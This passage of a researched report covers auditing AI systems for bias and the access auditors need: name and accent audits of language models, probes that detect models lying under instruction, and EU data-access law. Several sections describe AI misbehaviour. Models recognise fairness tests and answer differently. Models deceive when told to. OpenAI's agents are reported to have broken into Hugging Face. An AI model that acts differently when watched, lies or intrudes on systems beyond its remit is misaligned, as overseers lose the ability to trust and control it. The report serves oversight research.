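For rates of 50% and 45%, this is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases per group. For 50% and 40%, it is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases. Detecting the diluted 2-point gap in the names example would take about 25 times as many cases as detecting the undiluted 10-point gap.

This makes differences in outcomes for small groups harder to detect. Adding cases from the majority helps only to a limited extent, because the small group's own rate remains uncertain. Even if auditors knew the majority's rate was exactly 50%, they would need about 780 members of the small group to detect a rate of 45% with the same reliability. With 100 members, they could reliably detect only gaps of at least 13 or 14 points.

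Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran into this limit. Their first study gave four models six invented cases of acute pain and changed only the patient's race and sex. No difference remained statistically significant after correction, but for decisions about opioids they couldn't rule out gaps of around 20 percentage points. They rightly describe this as no detected difference, which doesn't show that the models treat patients equally.

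Testing many groups causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If auditors run 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and the sample needed to tell 50% from 40% rises from 385 to about 730 per group. This again makes small groups harder to test, because an audit that covers more groups needs more people from each. In *AgentFairBench*, only four of 34 reported results remained statistically significant after correction.

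### What résumé audits of language models have found

The largest recent audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of fictional candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026 played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

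Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers reveal a preference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model from 2023, there were 1,396 such pairs. The white name won in 953 and the Black name in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. With so few split pairs, about 1,000 independent pairs would have been enough to detect a 2.12-point gap with 80% power. An audit of unrelated applicants, half of whom got interviews, would have needed about 8,700 applicants in each group to detect the same gap with the same power.

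None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names even after correction for multiple tests, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model. The pattern was similar for sex, as GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men and most later models favoured women.

Other audits agree only in part.

| Audit | What differed between versions | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
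| Karvonen and Marks | Mainly names and pronouns | Commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | Gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 2.12 points for white names in 2023; later no clear gap, or up to 3.01 points for Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Five recent models | None of 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and triage survived correction |
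| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, memberships and descriptive wording | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini | Salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for male versions |

Vohra and Ravikiran did more than most to show that their test could have found a bias. They planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and measured 0.48 when the planted disparity was 0.50, although they could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. Their hiring data also make it unlikely that there was a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

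The salary result looks like a contradiction because Keita and colleagues changed more than sex. They also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe each sex. They separated the two effects in a follow-up on 300 résumés. When the descriptions were identical, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when the prompt specified a senior expert. The masculine descriptions raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. A name-only audit may therefore underestimate how much a woman loses when her referees call her warm.

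*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models also responded to the wording of job advertisements, favouring non-white candidates when the language was inclusive and penalising them when it was coded language about cultural fit. On this evidence, simple name tests of newer models largely no longer show the old preference for white names, but those results don't establish how a particular employer's system behaves.

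### Scoring the same words in different accents

Some companies already use AI to transcribe and score interview answers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), so an applicant's voice can matter too. Researchers at the University of Washington tested this with models from Google and OpenAI. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the models gave better scores to speakers from America and Britain than to those from China and Nigeria, although all of them read from the same script.

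The shared script rules out grammar, vocabulary and the quality of the answer as explanations. But speakers also differ in pace, pitch and recording quality, which can affect a model's judgement, so the script isolates accent less neatly than a copied résumé isolates a name. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) altered recordings and found that speaking rate had a noticeably larger effect than volume. An accent audit therefore needs several speakers per accent, or the effect of one slow reader may be mistaken for a penalty against a whole country's accent.

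Synthetic voices make it easier for auditors to control pace and volume, but they may hide harm to accented speakers. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners found cloned voices easier to understand than the original recordings, and the improvement was greater for accented speakers. If models show the same pattern, an audit that uses cloned voices will underestimate the penalty for accented speech.

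Tests with other recordings support the general finding but differ on its size. *VIBE* (2026) found accent bias in two separate collections of real speech, and largely the same models did worst in both. In the second collection, which had only 24 speakers, the bias was strongest when models gave advice and weakest when they reviewed job candidates. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won 31.6% of head-to-head quality comparisons, the lowest share of any accent. But when the researchers had a judging model pick the best and worst answers from each group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

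### Testing a model that keeps changing

A language model may give different answers to the same question. Auditors often set its "temperature" to zero so that it always chooses the most likely next word, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that this doesn't guarantee identical output. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% where the decision involved caution over controlled substances. Auditors need to rerun unchanged prompts to measure this instability before they attribute a changed answer to race. In the audit of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.8% of pairs received different answers, which would prove little by itself. The evidence of bias is that these differences favoured white names by more than two to one, when random changes should have favoured each side about equally.

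Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time, as they did when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually described a test of fairness or bias. The researchers learned more by hiding the comparison among candidates of varying quality. In that test, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial difference they measured, so auditors should shuffle the order.

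A company can replace the model behind a product without telling anyone, and then the audit describes a system that no longer exists. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026. Auditors should record the date, version and settings, save every exchange, and keep their test cases so they can rerun them.

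Most of these audits use the API, the interface through which programmers send requests to a model. But modern AI systems rarely consist of a single model (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026). A product built on the same model may add hidden instructions, the user's history, search results and filters, and these additions can create bias that a test of the model alone misses. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in four models until they added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They then found gaps of up to 12 points, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate.

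Auditors can avoid this problem by testing the product itself, usually with automated accounts, though this is slower and the company may block them. They still can't tell whether a bias comes from the model or from the hidden instructions, because separating the two requires more access than an ordinary user has.

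## How much access does a sound audit need?

Auditors who want to find the cause of a bias need more access than an ordinary user has, and companies usually resist giving it. Whether the extra access is worth pressing for depends on the question being investigated, because some audits require examining the inside of the model and others gain little from it.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

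Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs, as any user of a public chatbot can. That is enough to submit matched applications, count wrong answers or search for questions that produce harmful replies. Outsiders don't have even this access to many decision systems. For example, an auditor can't send a thousand invented claims to a welfare agency's fraud software unless the agency agrees.

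Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, often the probability behind each answer. If a lender's model approves anyone who scores above 50%, and two matched applicants score 95% and 51%, a black-box auditor sees only two approvals. A grey-box auditor also sees that one applicant was nearly rejected. Some grey-box auditors also get activations, the numbers that a neural network's hidden layers compute between input and output.

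White-box access gives an auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training). The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to everything around the model, such as training data, source code, design documents and the company's own test results. Auditors use it to trace a problem to its source and to find out what the developers knew. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, its news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight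 of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the ranking formula could have asked about the fivefold weight in 2017.

Documents can't replace tests of the model, however, and nor can a plan of the system. Cen and Alur explain that developers can train many models from the same data, and these may differ in accuracy and fairness. When X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system, readers learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed. But they couldn't work out exactly how the system would behave, because the plan didn't include the weights. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors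 should always get at least black-box access to the trained model.

### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and a few documents. Some companies wanted to keep access that limited. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and described what such testing misses.

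Their most general point is that a limited number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. A black-box auditor can try many questions and find no difference, but the next question might produce one. A white-box auditor can also check whether a classifier can work out the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander to them. It still isn't proof, because the classifier may be too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

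Black-box auditors also can't test a model separately from the filters on its inputs and outputs. If a company knows the test questions, it can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't help much, since the explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

The evidence on attacks is more mixed. Researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. This supports the claim that seeing inside a model helps auditors find failures, but it also means outsiders could find serious failures in the closed models without seeing inside them.

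The two 2024 papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur also think that black-box access is sometimes too little, for instance because it reveals nothing about the developers' intentions, which much of US law takes into account. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test that starts from a legal presumption. If the law presumes that hiring software treats groups equally, the auditor has to overturn that presumption and should get whatever access is needed to collect the evidence. If the law presumed the opposite, the company would have to produce the evidence and would have a reason to open its files.

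Neither paper measured how much a given amount of access improves an audit, so companies could still dispute auditors' claims that they needed it.

### An experiment with access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an earlier contest in which a team with access to a language model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. In their own experiment, they tested whether more queries or computing power could make up for less access. Their simulated auditor was a "probe", a small neural network that learns to carry out an audit from examples with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and how many adjustable parameters it had, which was their measure of the auditor's computing capacity.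 They ran each combination 64 times because chance affects how well a probe learns.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect answers that the developer has misreported | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
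| Detect lies by a language model | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Seeing inside the model did little to improve estimates of the gap between groups. Access to the model's scores and hidden layers reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A bigger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor already has those outputs.

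More queries make both averages more precise. If an auditor sends 50 applications from each group and the system approves about half of them, the standard error of the gap is 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, which auditors of public language models can send, the standard error falls to 1 point.

By contrast, the probe did no better than guessing at detecting misreported answers when it saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction. Its task was to judge whether the answer it received was really the model's answer to the question. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had.

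Averaged over all the query and computing budgets, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, especially when the probe had access to the model's internals. If the company runs the tests and passes on only the final decisions, auditors may therefore be unable to detect cheating. If the system is also open to the public, they can at least compare its answers with the ones the company supplied.

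The lie-detection task used real language models (versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). Each model judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes after being told to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the answer but not the instruction.

Access to one hidden layer improved the probes' scores more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. Probes with 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output averaged 0.92, compared with 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Using that layer with 3,000 transcripts raised the average to 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

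The value of access varied by model. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also an exception to the general pattern in that more transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers. A rule that grants auditors a fixed amount of access could therefore give them more than enough for one model and too little for another.

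The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful intention, changed their answer under similar pressure, or contradicted their established description of themselves. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The score for answers changed under pressure was close to chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More training data generally made the probes slightly worse at spotting unfamiliar lies, and more access also made them worse at spotting some kinds.

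This is probably because every lie in the training data followed an instruction to lie, so the probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction. An auditor with one of these probes could report that a model shows no sign of a familiar kind of lie, but couldn't certify that the model is honest.

### What the simulated audits can't show

The small classifiers each had five inputs and learned from artificial data. A real hiring product is far more complicated, and real applicants leave gaps in their forms. The experiment can't show whether a few hidden layers would matter as little in a fairness audit of such a product.

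The simulated auditors also had help that real auditors lack. The researchers trained a probe to estimate fairness gaps using 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps they already knew. A real auditor usually has only one system, whose gap the audit is meant to find. For the lie detectors, the researchers likewise knew which replies were lies. Someone auditing a company's model would first have to collect examples of it lying, and would need the company's permission to record the hidden layers.

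Goyal and colleagues varied only what the probe could see of the model's workings for each query. They didn't test access to weights, training data or internal documents, or let the auditor choose each question based on earlier answers. Their fairness result therefore doesn't justify withholding documents or applicants' records, or show that 100 queries are enough for a fairness audit. It does suggest that a campaign group that can count on only limited goodwill from the organisation it is auditing should ask for more queries before it asks for access to hidden layers.

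### When an organisation shares records

Welfare agencies and courts rarely let outsiders query their software, but they may share records of past decisions. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with such records to test how privacy measures affect the results. They trained one model on data about 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia to predict who would reoffend. Another predicted which of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York had public health insurance. The simulated auditors then compared how the Georgia model treated Black and white people, and how the New York model treated white people and a combined group of Black and Native American people.

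The least intrusive option is for the organisation to release only totals for each group. For the parole model, the totals would show how many Black people the model flagged who did reoffend, how many it flagged who didn't, and so on. Auditors can calculate selection rates and error rates from these totals alone. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such totals to examine how a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits had treated different groups. It couldn't query the algorithm or see the information behind each decision, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

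Even totals can reveal information about one person, particularly in a small group. If an agency publishes a count before and after someone joins the data, the difference reveals how the algorithm treated that person. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number to each count before release. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), controls the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.05 this factor is 1.05, so the published figures reveal almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data. Protection is weaker at ε = 0.5, where the factor is 1.65.

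In the method that Zaccour and colleagues tested, the average size of the random number is 1/ε, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 people at ε = 0.05. If a model flags 2,000 of 5,000 people, an error of 20 changes the 40% rate by only 0.4 percentage points. If it flags 20 people in a group of 50, the same error could double the count.

In the simulations, the noisy totals gave reliable estimates even at ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000 records, but with 1,000 records ε had to be about 0.5. Most organisations hold enough records to publish useful totals with strong protection, except for the smallest groups. Members of these groups are the easiest to identify and often have the most reason to want an audit. Auditors also can't use totals to find out why a gap exists or to examine a group that nobody counted. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish totals routinely and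 to give auditors individual records as well.

When an organisation gives auditors only some of its individual records, their estimates have more random error. In one case, the parole model was 7 percentage points more likely to flag Black people, but more than 10% of the estimates from samples of 1,000 records, and 25% of those from samples of 500, wrongly showed that it was less likely to flag them.

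Missing columns can be worse, because the auditor may not know they are missing. When the simulated auditors ran incomplete records through the model, losing even one important feature could mislead them. Their estimates also became unreliable after they lost the five to seven least important features in the parole data, or the two or three least important in the insurance data. Where the true disparity was large, missing columns made it look smaller.

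When only one group's records had gaps, the results showed a disparity where there was none and slightly understated a large one. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), Zaccour and colleagues argue that people should take a worrying disparity seriously even if the auditor's data was imperfect, since incomplete data is more likely to hide a disparity. That is reasonable, provided the auditor first checks whether one group's records have more gaps than the other's.

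If the organisation also withholds the model's decisions, auditors can try to rebuild the model from the records. This worked in the simulations, but the auditors knew what type of model to build and which settings to use. For the parole model, they also needed about 2.6 times as many records to get reliable results.

### Why synthetic data can hide a disparity

Some organisations would rather share synthetic data, which are invented records with statistical patterns similar to those in the real data. A synthetic dataset might contain the right proportions of women, graduates and prisoners without describing any real person. But an audit depends on the relationship between group membership and the model's decisions, and the software that generates the data can weaken that relationship while reproducing the others.

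Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators. Data from one, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal every time, whether the real disparity was large or small. The other three preserved part of the difference between fair and unfair cases but still understated the disparities. An auditor who received such data could honestly report that a discriminatory system was fair.

The researchers had created the large disparities artificially by changing which people belonged to which group, so real disparities might survive better. Yuan and Wang (2025) tested this in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, and they favour the method. They propose that auditors generate synthetic data as soon as they receive real records, then delete the originals so that hackers cannot steal them. On three public datasets, fairness measures from real and synthetic data differed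 by less than 0.1 on average, which they consider reasonably accurate.

Their own figures suggest otherwise. One of their models used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The gap between women's and men's rates of positive predictions was 19.3 percentage points in the real data but 1.1 points in the synthetic data. The average error looks better because several of the real gaps were small. For this model, a method that reported no gap on any of the six measures would have had an average error of 0.092 and would also have passed.

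Synthetic data can exaggerate gaps too. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates between the sexes grew from 2.5 to 8 points. Yuan and Wang found that the results improved when they set the generator to preserve the link between sex and the real outcome. That helps only if the auditor knows in advance which links matter, and the auditor may be looking for one that nobody expected. Synthetic records are useful for checking that an auditor's software runs, but the final figures should come from real records.

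### Trade secrets, privacy and security

The trade-secret objection is much stronger for some kinds of access than for others. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model, so a company has good reason to guard it. A competitor would learn little about how to build a system from the number of women and men it rejected. Black-box access carries some risk, because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. But a company that already sells this access to the public has little reason to refuse it to an auditor because of that risk.

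An auditor who fails to keep people's criminal or medical records private could harm those the audit was meant to help. Removing names isn't enough, because someone may recognise a person from the remaining details. But removing enough detail to make the data safe to publish can also make it useless. Zaccour and colleagues note that EU data protection law requires personal data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary.

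Giving auditors a copy of a model's weights also adds a security risk, because thieves have one more target. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues respond that companies already trust employees with this information, and that employees who move to a competitor may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets.

A secure research environment largely answers all three objections, because auditors examine the data inside it and take away only their results. They might work in a room at the company or through a remote connection that lets them run tests but not copy the model or the records. Financial auditors and inspectors, such as the more than 300 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employs to visit nuclear facilities, have long worked under similar restrictions. Researchers have audited recommendation systems at LinkedIn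 and Dailymotion with a tool that returned totals protected by differential privacy.

With remote access, an auditor could reconstruct a model's weights from some combinations of internal values, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Alternatively, auditors could write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the company could run the finished tests on the real ones. This protects the company well, but the auditors have to trust the results it sends back. An independent host, such as a regulator, could run the tests instead.

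Tiered access limits the risk by giving auditors only the access their question requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI companies. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the next level, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Only some of the audit team would see especially sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

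This makes sense technically, but it gives the company a say in who reaches the upper tiers and on what terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the conditions of one such arrangement. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits to answer seven agreed questions. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and excluded its planned remedies from the investigation. It could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except the investigation's general scope and terms. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved.

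In return, OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back when they said their data was incomplete. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Auditors who test a public product don't need an invitation, so they don't have this reason to be tactful.

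External researchers and civil society groups typically have only black-box access, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, while regulators may have grey-box or white-box access. These researchers and groups can therefore answer only some of the following questions without help.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat matched people differently? | Black-box, with enough queries | How many real people it has harmed |
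| Did one group get fewer favourable decisions? | Totals of decisions for each group, if necessary with differential privacy | Why the gap exists; very small groups |
| Did the system make more mistakes about one group? | Totals that also record what happened afterwards | Whether the recorded outcomes are themselves biased |
| Which applicants lost out, and what do they have in common? | Complete individual records in a secure environment | Causes that the records don't cover |
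| Does a bias come from the model or from the product around it? | Separate black-box access to the model and the product | Which part of the model is responsible |
| Did the company report the model's real answers? | Grey-box, with at least the raw scores and preferably hidden layers | Whether the company has altered the internal data too |
| Is a language model telling a known kind of lie? | Reply texts and many labelled examples for a rough answer; one hidden layer for a better one | Unfamiliar kinds of lie |
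| Can suppressed harmful abilities return? | Permission to fine-tune the model | Abilities that the auditor didn't try to revive |
| Did the developers know about the harm? | Outside-the-box, including internal tests and design documents | Anything that nobody wrote down |

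## Can outsiders get that access?

Auditors who know which records they need still need a way to make the organisation hand them over. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the strongest right to demand records, but only from the largest online platforms and search engines. Elsewhere, outsiders depend on affected people asking for their own data, or they test systems without permission and risk a lawsuit.

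### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports 28 designated companies after the additions of August 2026. Their services include Facebook, TikTok, X, LinkedIn and Google's search engine. Each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include illegal content, discrimination and damage to elections. Article 40 lets outside researchers study the same risks.

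Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform, such as posts. Anyone can read posts one at a time, but an auditor measuring how often hateful posts stay up needs many thousands. Platforms used to offer tools for collecting them, but X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed its tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*). Researchers now apply directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and use it only to study systemic risks. They don't need a university post, so staff at a non-profit campaign group can qualify.

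Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. At a conference in Hamburg in September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS suggested that researchers might request, for example, data on how a platform profiles its users and how it flags problematic content, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers have also asked for the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. These results would be especially valuable to auditors because the tests are experiments on real people, which outsiders can only approximate with invented accounts.

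Only a "vetted researcher" can use Article 40(4). Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, lists seven criteria. Four concern the applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and have adequate data protection in place. The other three require that the project needs the requested data, contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and produces results that anyone can read for free. Researchers outside the EU can also apply if they study risks inside it, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. But a newspaper or a drivers' union would normally have to find a university willing to apply.

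Researchers apply through an EU portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They may apply in their own country, but the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that the local regulator only makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve it. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.

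If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, in the Law Reform Commission's text, obliges the platform to comply, though not necessarily at once. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, describes how a platform can ask for an amendment, enter mediation or appeal. The DSA allows a platform to ask for an amendment only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must then suggest another way to meet the request. Even after the data arrives, the regulator monitors the researchers and can end their access. Under the same Irish Act, applicants whom the regulator turns down have 14 days to ask for a review.

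### No approvals in the first eleven months

Researchers have been able to apply for data under Article 40(4) since late October 2025. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. Some were still with the regulators and the rest had been decided, but none had led to any data being shared. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said that week that regulators were getting closer to granting access. Four months later, Weller told the Hamburg conference that regulators still hadn't approved any requests. The rules for applicants have kept changing, and by December 2026 the Irish regulator was on the third version of its guidance.

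*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one team's rejected application in detail. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't reliably supply, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of the seven criteria.

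Some of the failures were technical. The applicants worked full time at universities but couldn't prove it, because their documents weren't in one of the Irish regulator's official languages. Other failures were substantive. The regulator wanted better evidence that the data would be secure, a fuller justification for the data and dates requested, and a clearer account of how the applicants would publish results without exposing personal information. Goanta and Iamnitchi had used the kind of data plans that had won them research grants. They concluded that applying is a legal procedure, and that a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff need to prepare the application together.

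They accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards and blame themselves for applying before the guidance was ready. That seems a little generous to the regulators. Language had already been an obstacle in 2024. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* reports that 27 requests sent across all the EU member states that year produced no meaningful data, and that one authority replied that requests in a foreign language were inadmissible. The delay also matters more for research on an election than on most subjects. Romania's courts annulled the 2024 vote and the country voted again in May 2025, five months before anyone could apply for the data.

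The burden falls hardest on small organisations. A large university has lawyers and information security staff to help a researcher, but a community group's research partner may not. A study that compares several platforms needs a separate application for each one. Platforms argued for strict conditions when the rules were being written, because they considered the data highly sensitive and didn't trust researchers to look after it. According to Bruns, the same companies regularly sell such data. This weakens their argument about the data they sell, but not about private messages or other records they keep to themselves.

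### Enforcing access to public data

The Commission has had more success with Article 40(12), because it can fine a platform that obstructs researchers. It began proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. It found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping, and that X's process for applying for data access created unnecessary obstacles. The decision also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate advertising archive.

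In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to put this right, which covers transparency and researchers' access, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out. If X meets that deadline, researchers will get proper access in January 2027, more than three years after the case began.

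Other cases are less advanced. The European Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had denied researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). The finding isn't final, and Meta disagreed with any suggestion that it had broken the law (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*). Researchers may not be able to speed things up by suing. EU case law hasn't clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA against the largest platforms, or whether only the Commission can (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

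### What ChatGPT's designation opens up

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web and has enough users. As Peers explains, a designated service must assess and reduce its systemic risks, pay for independent audits, explain its algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. These duties take effect four months after designation, in December 2026.

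Article 40(12) will probably help less with ChatGPT than with a social network, because chatbot conversations are private, which leaves little public data to collect. Article 40(4) could help much more. Researchers can already send ChatGPT thousands of invented questions about voting or self-harm, but they can't find out how many real people ask such questions or what answers they get. A vetted researcher could ask for totals, or for conversations with identifying details removed, and might also learn whether OpenAI's own tests had found a problem before the public did.

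The applicant would have to show that the question concerns a systemic risk in the EU. OpenAI could also argue that some functions, such as writing code, aren't part of a search engine. Nobody has yet tested how far the designation extends. The designation also doesn't help an auditor who wants to study a different company's product built on the same model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

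### Why the AI Act gives outside auditors little

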